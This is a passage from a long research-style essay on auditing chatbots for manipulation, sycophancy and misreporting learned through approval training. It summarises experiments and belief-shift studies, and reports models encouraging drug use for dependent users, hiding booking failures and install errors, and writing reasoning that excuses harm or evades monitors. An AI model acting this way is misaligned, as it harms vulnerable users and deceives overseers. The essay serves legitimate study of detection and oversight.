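The tests would mostly have missed the manipulation. Scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting were gameable, meaning they rewarded encouragement of harmful plans, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful plans in therapy conversations almost as much as before. A developer relying on the scores would have thought the safety data had worked.

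The benchmarks probably missed the models' learned habits because a quiz question has little in common with a conversation in which someone wants permission to gamble. A benchmark containing such conversations might do better, but its designers would have to suspect the problem first. It is less likely that the habits were too narrow to appear anywhere else, because some did carry over to new situations. For example, the model that had learned to talk undecided users into taking risks also lied consistently about bookings, although it had never trained on them.

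### Model judges

A developer can have a language model read transcripts and look for manipulation, instead of using a fixed benchmark. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter their training data this way. It was good at spotting overt cases, such as encouraging violence or endorsing extreme political views, but often missed subtler ones, in which the assistant put a customer off booking or nudged an undecided user towards a risk. The researchers had told the model that customers couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this didn't seem to help much.

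The verdict could also depend on what the judge was told about the user. For milder problems, such as overspending, the model that measured harm counted encouragement as harmful only if its input described the user as gullible. A judge given only the messages may therefore approve a reply that would look harmful to someone who knew the user.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested judges more systematically. They listed ten categories of "hidden intention", including emotional manipulation, covert advertising and false claims of authority. They set up two small models to produce responses showing each one, along with an equal number of harmless responses, and tested whether eleven larger models could tell the two kinds apart. One version of the test gave the judge the category to look for, and another gave it only a general description of manipulation. Three of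 the judges also did a version that gave all ten definitions at once.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of harmless responses the judge flagged, and the second is the share of manipulative responses it missed.

| Judge | Told the category | Given all ten definitions | Given a general description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 9% | 19% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 21% / 18% | 10% / 27% |
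| o3 | 10% / 22% | 13% / 33% | 3% / 52% |

With only a general description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative responses. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2 per cent but flagged 66 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 missed more than the much older GPT-4.1, and models that reason before answering had no consistent advantage. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one such judge, QwQ-32B, and found that the reasoning often led it to judge a manipulative response harmless. Half the responses in this test were manipulative, but the proportion is probably much lower in ordinary use, where even the lower false-alarm rates would be a serious problem.

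Some of the errors may come from the labels. The ten categories include vague hedging and excessive caution, which many people wouldn't call manipulation, and a judge could lose marks for spotting a real tactic other than the one the researchers had planted. Srivastav and colleagues argue that real cases would be harder to detect, because their test cases were overt and confined to a single reply. This seems right for a judge that reads one reply at a time, especially if the manipulation was learned through approval training, since raters are likely to mark down manipulation they notice. But an auditor can judge several replies together.

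The judges saw only the text, so their task didn't depend on whether the manipulation was intended. A judge can therefore flag a manipulative cue (a recognisable tactic, such as false urgency) even when a model produces it without any intent to manipulate. Counting these cues doesn't show whether they changed anyone's beliefs. A judge with a single transcript also can't tell whether the assistant would have given someone else different advice.

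### The same request from different users

An auditor can send the same request many times, changing only what the model knows about the user, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues did this informally with the therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users. It replied differently to two almost identical users, depending on their character traits. In another check, a user asked a model trained in the therapy setting about trying methamphetamine. With no description of the user, the model advised against it. When the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

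Most real differences will be smaller, so an auditor needs many pairs. Suppose she sends 1,000 requests twice, once from a user described as dependent on the chatbot and once from a user described as independent. In 900 pairs, the assistant encourages both users or neither. In 70 it encourages only the dependent user, and in 30 only the independent one. If the description made no difference, the 100 mixed pairs should divide about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5. A split of 70 to 30 is four standard deviations from even, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The assistant encourages dependent users 4 percentage points more often, and the auditor can measure this without a theory of the model's goals.

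She still has to decide whether the difference is harmful. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used chatbots with four questions about quitting smoking, written as if from 12 users who differed in age and expertise. Every chatbot named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. This may be appropriate, because US regulators haven't approved these medicines for adolescents. Five of the six also gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Experts may not need them, but one was a pulmonologist who smoked, and even a doctor may not remember everything. The users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the differences to age or expertise alone.

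Varying one trait at a time would help with this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another useful control, in which the model answers once with no description of the user, once with the right description and once with a description of a very different person. If the wrong description increases sycophancy as much as the right one, the model is reacting to the presence of a description rather than its content.

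*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the preference in a user's profile, and 94.8 per cent of the model's responses switched sides. The researchers also tested 1,000 sycophantic cases with 20 kinds of personal information, and classified 5.5 per cent as specific to one profile and 57.8 per cent as a general tendency. The profile determined which side the model took, but the tendency to take the user's side was often general.

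A matched test that changes only the customer will miss a habit the assistant shows with everyone, such as telling every customer that a failed booking succeeded. The test can also miss a habit if the auditor varies the wrong trait. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, gameable users differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harmful plans for people who liked red. An auditor who compared gullible users with independent ones would probably have found no difference.

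In another version, the two groups had identical descriptions, so the model could distinguish them only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. A test that changes only the opening description wouldn't reveal this difference, because the cue comes from what the user says later.

Researchers can partly automate the choice of traits. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of job, loan and university applications and suggest attributes that might affect decisions. A program then created versions of each application with and without each attribute and ran a paired test like the one above. This method rediscovered known biases, such as gender bias, and found others that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as bias based on how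 formally an applicant wrote. But a model looking for attributes that might matter could still overlook one that seems irrelevant, such as a favourite colour.

### What models wrote in their scratchpads

Auditors often hope that a model's written reasoning will explain why it gave an answer. Williams and colleagues gave one of their therapy models a scratchpad that the user couldn't see. They told it to state its goals, ask itself why it had them, and keep asking until it reached the root of its motivation. The model hadn't used a scratchpad in training, so the ratings had never directly rewarded or penalised what it wrote there.

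In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, a user who had been off methamphetamine for three days was too tired to work and asked about taking a small dose. When he was described as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and planned not to mention the harm the drug did him. It also wrote that agreeing with him would keep him coming back. When he was instead described as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model planned to warn him about relapsing.

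Some traces contained more explicit plans to manipulate people, usually for their supposed benefit. In rare cases, the model wrote about keeping power over the user's life without mentioning the user's benefit. The researchers also tried a description in which thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one trace, it claimed instead that he would die if he didn't take it.

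The plans appear to show an intention to manipulate, but the model may have invented that motive because the instructions kept pressing it for a deeper one. It may already have been disposed to recommend the drug and written whatever made the recommendation sound reasoned. The friendly justifications are no better as evidence of good intentions, because the model could have produced them in the same way. A researcher could test whether a stated motive affects the advice by rewriting that part of the trace and checking whether the advice changes.

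Adding a scratchpad can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the booking setting, the trained model typically made up booking details without a scratchpad. With one, it stopped making things up but still didn't mention the error, reasoning that doing so wouldn't be helpful and that the user should feel confident about the trip.

A monitor that searches for plans to harm or deceive may find nothing wrong with this trace, because the trace describes a wish to help. But the trace also includes the decision to leave out the error, so a monitor could catch it by ignoring the stated motive and looking for relevant information the model decided to withhold. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found more generally that models trained towards a behaviour learn to write reasoning that excuses it. They point out that this reasoning can mislead a monitor even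 if it accurately records how the model reached its answer.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Current models reason in writing much better than the small ones Williams and colleagues used, but their written reasoning still often omits what influenced their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each model had to take a position on a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, after seeing signs of the user's views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. Some were direct statements of the user's preference, and others only implied it.

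The researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm position when it knew nothing about the user. They then checked whether the written reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, since a model can mention a preference without admitting that it is acting on it. The main measure is

unstated tailoring = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to do so. If half of the answers follow the preference and 80 per cent of those say so, unstated tailoring is 10 per cent. If only 20 per cent say so, it rises to 40 per cent.

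In all 15 models, V was lower when the model had to infer the preference, and also when the information came through a tool. Depending on the model, V was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. A second judge gave higher values of V for every model, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates. The lower V with tools is a problem for anyone monitoring assistants that keep notes on their users or read their email, since these assistants would often learn about a user's weaknesses through a tool. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer measurably helped the monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message.

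Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In the cases where adding the applicant's religion changed the decision, religion appeared as a factor in the reasoning only 12.4 per cent of the time. Instead, the model described the same debts as too large in one version of the application and manageable in the other. They note that such omissions undermine monitoring whether or not the model is hiding anything deliberately.

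Written reasoning is more informative when a task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task, but that a model may also keep writing long after settling on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt said so less than 20 per cent of the time. A model doesn't need to work anything out to agree with a user or praise her plan. A plot to deceive someone over many steps would probably need written planning, so a monitor is more likely to find such a plot than a simple habit of flattery.

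### Hiding from tests and being selected by them

In one respect, a habit should be easier to catch than a plan, because a model without a plan has no reason to behave better during a test. If it has learned to encourage people who describe themselves as dependent, it should do the same in a test that includes such a description. Williams and colleagues' models reliably changed their behaviour when the researchers supplied the relevant traits. When someone confronted a model about treating users differently, it sometimes admitted doing so and defended the practice. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by at most 7 percentage points.

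A habit may still not appear in a test that doesn't resemble the conversations where the model learned it. The result would look the same as if the model had recognised the test and behaved well.

Tests also affect which models a developer keeps. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an assistant, of which 60 have no misleading habit, 20 have an obvious one and 20 have a subtle one. A test rejects 90 per cent of the versions with obvious habits and 10 per cent of those with subtle habits, and passes all the others. That leaves 80 versions, of which two have an obvious habit and 18 a subtle one. The test was worth running, because it cut the share with a misleading habit from 40 to 25 per cent. But 90 per cent of the remaining misleading habits are subtle, up from half, and running the same test again would find few of them.

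Suppose the developer then tries four of the passing versions on users and releases the one they like best. If users always prefer a version with a misleading habit, the released version will have one whenever at least one of the four does. The chance of that is about 68 per cent (1 − 0.75⁴), compared with 87 per cent without the test. Real users wouldn't be so consistent, but even a weaker preference would undo some of the test's benefit. This can happen even if no version has information about the test.

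Training against a test can have a similar effect. When Williams and colleagues added safety data to the training, benchmark scores improved but most of the harm in therapy conversations remained. A developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and model selection, and running them only to estimate what the other tests have missed. These tests would still need to include the kind of conversations in which the habit appears. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can check a model's replies on the kind of conversations it trained on, so an outside auditor would need access to those conversations.

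## Experiments on people: measuring how far beliefs move

Researchers have to question a chatbot's users to find out whether any of them came to believe something false, because even a perfect count of the manipulative cues in its replies wouldn't show this. A belief-shift audit is an experiment that measures how people's beliefs change after using a system, compared with a control group.

### How a belief-shift audit works

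Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant misleads people about a sleep supplement that doesn't work. She recruits several hundred people and asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are that the supplement works. She then randomly assigns each person to talk to the assistant either about the supplement or about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the same claim again.

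Some ratings will change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. A person may think harder the second time, or give a more moderate answer after an extreme one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so these changes should be about the same size in both, and the auditor can remove them by subtracting one group's average change from the other's. She also gives each change a sign that shows whether the person moved towards the truth:

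shift = s × (rating after − rating before)

effect = average shift with the assistant − average shift in the control group

Here s is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the claim about the supplement is false, and average confidence in it rises from 40 to 52 among people who discussed it with the assistant and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The average shifts are then −12 and −3. The effect is −9, which means the assistant moved people an average of nine points away from the truth.

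This calculation uses no information about the assistant's intentions. The measured effect would be the same if the assistant had planned to sell the supplement, had a habit of reassuring hopeful users, or had picked up an error from the internet. An audit can also detect selective truth, because people's beliefs move even if every sentence they read is accurate. It works even when the developer never trained the model on approval but released the version that users liked best. But because the audit measures only how beliefs move, it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

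The meaning of the result depends on what the control group does. If the control group has an unrelated conversation, the auditor learns how much the assistant changes beliefs overall. If the group reads an article about the supplement, she learns whether the assistant misleads people more than the article does. If the group talks to an earlier version of the assistant, she learns what difference the later training made.

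### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro in three domains. In public policy, participants rated their support for a policy. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they stated a preference between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

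For each participant, the researchers chose at random which side to promote. About a third of participants read six cards with arguments for that side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote it. Under explicit steering, the researchers also told Gemini to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't ask for these cues and told Gemini not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

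The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Domain and outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
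|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, Gemini changed beliefs significantly more often than the cards did. Gemini also affected what people did. About 34 per cent of participants who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side of a policy, compared with 39 per cent under non-explicit steering and 40 per cent under explicit steering. In finance, people who had talked to Gemini were more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments.

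A language model then looked for eight manipulative cues in the public policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. But the two conditions didn't differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or behaviour in that domain. An auditor who only counted cues would have expected a much bigger difference.

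Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so the appeals themselves may not have made participants less likely to change their minds.

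The counts are also uncertain. The model that identified the cues was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version had flagged, its labels matched those of ordinary human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts agreed with the model more often than with ordinary raters, but did not agree closely with either.

In health, however, people under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who had read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, and they changed beliefs more often than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be due to its safety training. An audit can therefore find a small effect because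 the control condition was persuasive or because the model is harmless.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, donate or spend part of their bonus. A developer that audits a chatbot only on Americans can't assume the result will hold elsewhere.

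Gemini had a secret goal in both conditions, so the study doesn't test whether approval training makes a model misleading when nobody has told it which side to promote. A separate set of conversations, in which another language model played the participant, came closer to ordinary use. When Gemini was instructed to help this simulated participant decide, 1.9 per cent of its responses contained manipulative cues, compared with 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering and 64.5 per cent under explicit steering. Because no people took part, these conversations couldn't show whether the helpful version changed anyone's beliefs.

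### Selecting replies for persuasion

An earlier set of experiments measured what happens when developers optimise a model for its effect on beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

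The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, choosing replies this way made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

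This selection left the models' weights unchanged, as in the earlier example of showing users the highest-scoring of several answers, so the extra persuasion didn't require a new goal. But all the models already had instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that persuasion would arise without a goal. The experiment also rewarded persuasion more directly than approval does, since a thumbs-up rewards persuasion only if users who have changed their minds are more likely to give one.

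The loss of accuracy seems to have been a by-product. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Selecting for persuasion therefore favoured replies with more claims, and some of the added claims were wrong. To test whether falsehoods were themselves persuasive, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. It made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

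A monitor that looks for lies told to persuade would be looking for the wrong pattern. The persuasive replies contained more information, both true and false, and most of it was accurate. But selecting those replies still gave people more false information than they would otherwise have received.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believe differed only in the training that follows the initial learning from text. The newer release was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. It came out before the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. An outside team can therefore measure a change in influence between two versions without access to their weights. However, the researchers couldn't determine what caused the change, because they couldn't observe how OpenAI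 had trained either version.

When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. An audit that stops measuring straight after the conversation will therefore overstate the lasting effect.

### People's ratings of systems that mislead them

Experiments that collect both ratings and beliefs from the same participants can also test whether people give high ratings to replies that leave them worse informed.

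Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

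The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on the 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. Standard GPT-4o produced similar changes in the second experiment. The researchers didn't include a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

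In both experiments, participants rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They didn't rate it as more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that supported the theory was also supporting their judgement.

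The gap in argument ratings means that if one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the misleading chatbot would give the higher score roughly 59 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of selection pressure, a 55 per cent preference was enough to make flattery the usual answer when the penalty for drift was weak. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because these participants weren't rating replies for a developer and each of them saw only one chatbot. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the ratings favoured the chatbot that argued against the theory. The evidence that people prefer the misleading chatbot is therefore strongest for the two experiments in which GPT-4o was allowed to lie.

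In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when the chatbot argued for a theory and fell by 11 points when it argued against one. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the chatbot argued against the theory despite its instructions. But true statements could still mislead people. In the experiment where standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This supports the result from the simulated ideal reasoner, whom a chatbot misled by choosing which true facts to report. A fact-checker reading the transcripts would have found much less to object to than the change in belief suggests.

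Sycophantic advice is closer to what approval training is likely to produce, because the chatbot has no conclusion of its own to promote. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom users of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either supported that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic about as often as leading commercial systems, and another not to be sycophantic.

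| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

In the live conversations, sycophancy raised people's conviction that they were in the right by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, compared with the other group. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system, or making its tone less human, didn't significantly change the effects of sycophancy.

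The comparison group received advice that was more critical, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. A third group with no advice would show how much each kind of reply contributed. But the direction of the gap is clear enough for a developer to choose between two versions of a chatbot.

The preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) also reports that participants rated the sycophantic version's responses about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which could help to explain its effect on participants. The experiment shows that people reward sycophantic behaviour and that it changes their judgement, but it doesn't show that ratings made any chatbot sycophantic, because the researchers set the behaviour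 themselves.

### When a system misleads only a few people

A belief-shift audit usually reports an average, which can hide a large effect on a small group. In the experiments with simulated users, a model learned to encourage harmful plans only for the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for doing so. If a real assistant shifted the beliefs of 2 per cent of its users by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be 0.4 points.

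The number of people an auditor needs in each group depends on this average and on how much ratings vary from person to person:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the average shift and σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If σ is 25 and δ is 0.4, the auditor needs 15.7 × (25/0.4)², or about 61,000 people per group. Together, the two groups would be larger than the whole sample in Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments.

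If she can identify the affected users beforehand and recruit only them, the average shift is 20 points and she needs about 25 people per group. Finding these 50 people would mean screening about 2,500, but a short questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. Even a rough guess about who is affected makes the experiment much smaller. If she recruits people with a trait that raises the affected share from 2 to 20 per cent, the average shift is 4 points and she needs about 610 people per group.

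The researchers who studied conspiracy theories looked for such traits among their participants. Whether the chatbot argued for or against a theory made a difference of 17.5 points in the quarter of people whose beliefs were hardest to move, and 39.1 points in the quarter whose beliefs moved most easily. People who trusted AI more tended to move further, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age and political views were not reliably linked to susceptibility. These findings could help an auditor decide whom to recruit, but they concern a chatbot that was trying to persuade everyone. A habit learned from ratings might depend on something else, such as whether users mention being lonely, and an auditor who recruits by the wrong trait still needs about 61,000 people per group.

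Looking for unusually large shifts instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 5.5 per cent of people will move 40 points or more in a given direction by chance. The affected users would raise this figure to only 5.8 per cent, and detecting the difference would take about 85,000 people per group. More precise measurement helps more. If asking several questions about the same belief halves the standard deviation, the number of people needed to detect a difference in the average falls by three-quarters, to about 15,000.

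Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. A sycophantic chatbot may move people who lean towards a falsehood ten points further from the truth, and people who lean the other way ten points closer to it. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, and adding more participants would not reveal the two shifts. So the auditor has to report results separately for people with different initial beliefs.

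Ethics limits all these designs. An auditor may most need to recruit people who depend on a chatbot or are in a crisis, but it would be hard to justify showing them replies she suspects are harmful. The DeepMind team used invented supplements and small bonuses for a similar reason. Audits can therefore measure modest effects on ordinary people much more easily than severe effects on vulnerable people.

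### Whether a change in belief is manipulation

The main objection to this method is that it measures persuasion, which is often a good thing. For example, a chatbot might give someone good evidence that a supplement doesn't work, and she might change her mind as a result. Most definitions of manipulation concern how influence works, which a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't measure. Akbulut and colleagues accept this point and call their measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy", because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

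Recording whether each shift is towards or away from the truth answers part of the objection. Good evidence should move people towards the truth on average, so a system that consistently moves them away from it has a problem whatever method it uses. But the direction of a shift doesn't show whether the system manipulated anyone. A chatbot could use invented statistics to frighten a smoker into the correct belief that smoking is dangerous, and an honest summary of a flawed medical trial could lead readers to a false belief. Direction can also mislead when the evidence is mixed. If the evidence supports 60 per cent confidence in a claim and a conversation moves someone from 50 to 95, she has moved in the right direction but ended up further from a reasonable belief. An auditor can account for this by measuring her distance from 60 before and after the conversation.

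Comparing checkpoints is a stronger reply if the aim is to study approval training. The auditor randomly assigns people to the version from before this training or the one from after it, and tells neither version to persuade anyone. If both versions can draw on the same evidence but the later one leaves people with less accurate beliefs, their normal response to good evidence can't by itself explain the difference. The training must have changed what the model tells them or how it says it.

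The later version might still be worse for a reason unrelated to the ratings, such as a change in the mix of topics it trained on. A developer could check this with a third version, trained on the same conversations but with ratings from people who knew the relevant facts. If that version doesn't mislead people, the later version probably does so because its raters lacked those facts. None of the four studies made either comparison. Outside auditors usually can't make them, because developers rarely release the necessary versions of the model.

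Researchers can also ask participants whether they still accept the influence once they know how it worked. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot learned that it might have lied, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the earlier false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that most of them wouldn't have endorsed the change if they had known what caused it.

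But the correction was also a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, so it might have lowered belief in anything. Costello and colleagues partly tested this in their fourth experiment by giving the same kind of correction to people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. These people kept their new beliefs, so the correction didn't simply reverse whatever the first chatbot had done. This method works less well for flattery. People who enjoyed hearing that they were right may say they stand by their new opinion and defend it more firmly if someone challenges it. The auditor would need to show them what the chatbot left out, such as the other person's side of a conflict, before asking them to reconsider.

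Many questions have no agreed answer, including most of the political issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. In the study of sycophantic advice, Cheng and colleagues used the forum's verdicts as the standard for the imagined disputes, but a majority of forum users can be wrong, and nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. An auditor can still ask about facts that bear on these questions, such as what a policy would cost, and score the answers for accuracy.

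The auditor can also examine whether a chatbot's influence depends on the merits of a position. In the first conspiracy experiment, the chatbot moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it, although nearly all the theories were false. Influence that works equally well in either direction is a poor guide to the truth. To test an ordinary assistant that has not been told to persuade, she could give people with opposing views the same question and see whether the assistant moves each of them further towards the view they already held. If so, at least some of them are moving away from the best answer, even if nobody knows what that answer is.

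## Comparing actual outcomes with reported outcomes

People often act on what a chatbot tells them, and their actions can leave a record that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. An airline's system, for instance, shows whether a booking exists. An auditor can compare such records with what the user, an evaluator or the system itself reports, and repeat the comparison on versions of the model saved during training:

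gap = average reported outcome − average actual outcome

Suppose 70 per cent of an assistant's booking attempts succeed, both before and after training on customers' ratings. The assistant reports success 71 per cent of the time before training and 95 per cent afterwards, so the gap between reported and actual success grows from 1 to 25 percentage points. The auditor can conclude that training made the reports more favourable without improving the service, without knowing whether the assistant plans to mislead customers or just repeats a phrase that earned good ratings. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues showed this pattern, as did the models of Wen and colleagues, whose outputs won more approval while barely becoming more correct.

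The auditor has to look at the actual and reported outcomes as well as the gap between them. If a software fault made more bookings fail and the assistant's reports stayed the same, the gap would grow even though nothing had optimised the reports. Reports that improve while outcomes don't are the sign of optimisation. The tasks and raters also have to be the same for each version, because harder tasks or more generous raters could widen the gap.

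### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator can't see everything. In their model, the policy has full information, but the evaluator sees only a partial record, such as a log file. She rates what she thinks probably happened. Let G(s) be the actual value of a course of events s, and G_obs(s) the value she expects after seeing the record of it. The overestimation error is

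E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

and the underestimation error, E⁻, is the same with the two terms swapped. Averaging over everything a policy does gives the policy's own errors, along with its actual and apparent value.

Lang and colleagues then define two ways training can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that is actually best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it reduces the evaluator's underestimation error but has a lower actual value, because it sacrifices results for appearance. Neither definition depends on what the policy believes or aims at.

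In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The agent can hide any error message by adding a short instruction to its command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

| What happens after the drivers are installed | What the log shows about CUDA | Actual value | Value the evaluator expects |
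|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | Failure | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The evaluator's −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. The two ways of attempting the installation then compare as follows:

- errors shown: actual value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and apparent value also 3.5
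- errors hidden: actual value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but apparent value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even if the agent has no model of the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator overestimates the result by 1.5 on average.

With these values, hiding errors looks better unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. If she knew that the agent always hid its errors, she would not take an empty log as evidence of success, and hiding errors would no longer look better. Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears for an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider this case unrealistic.

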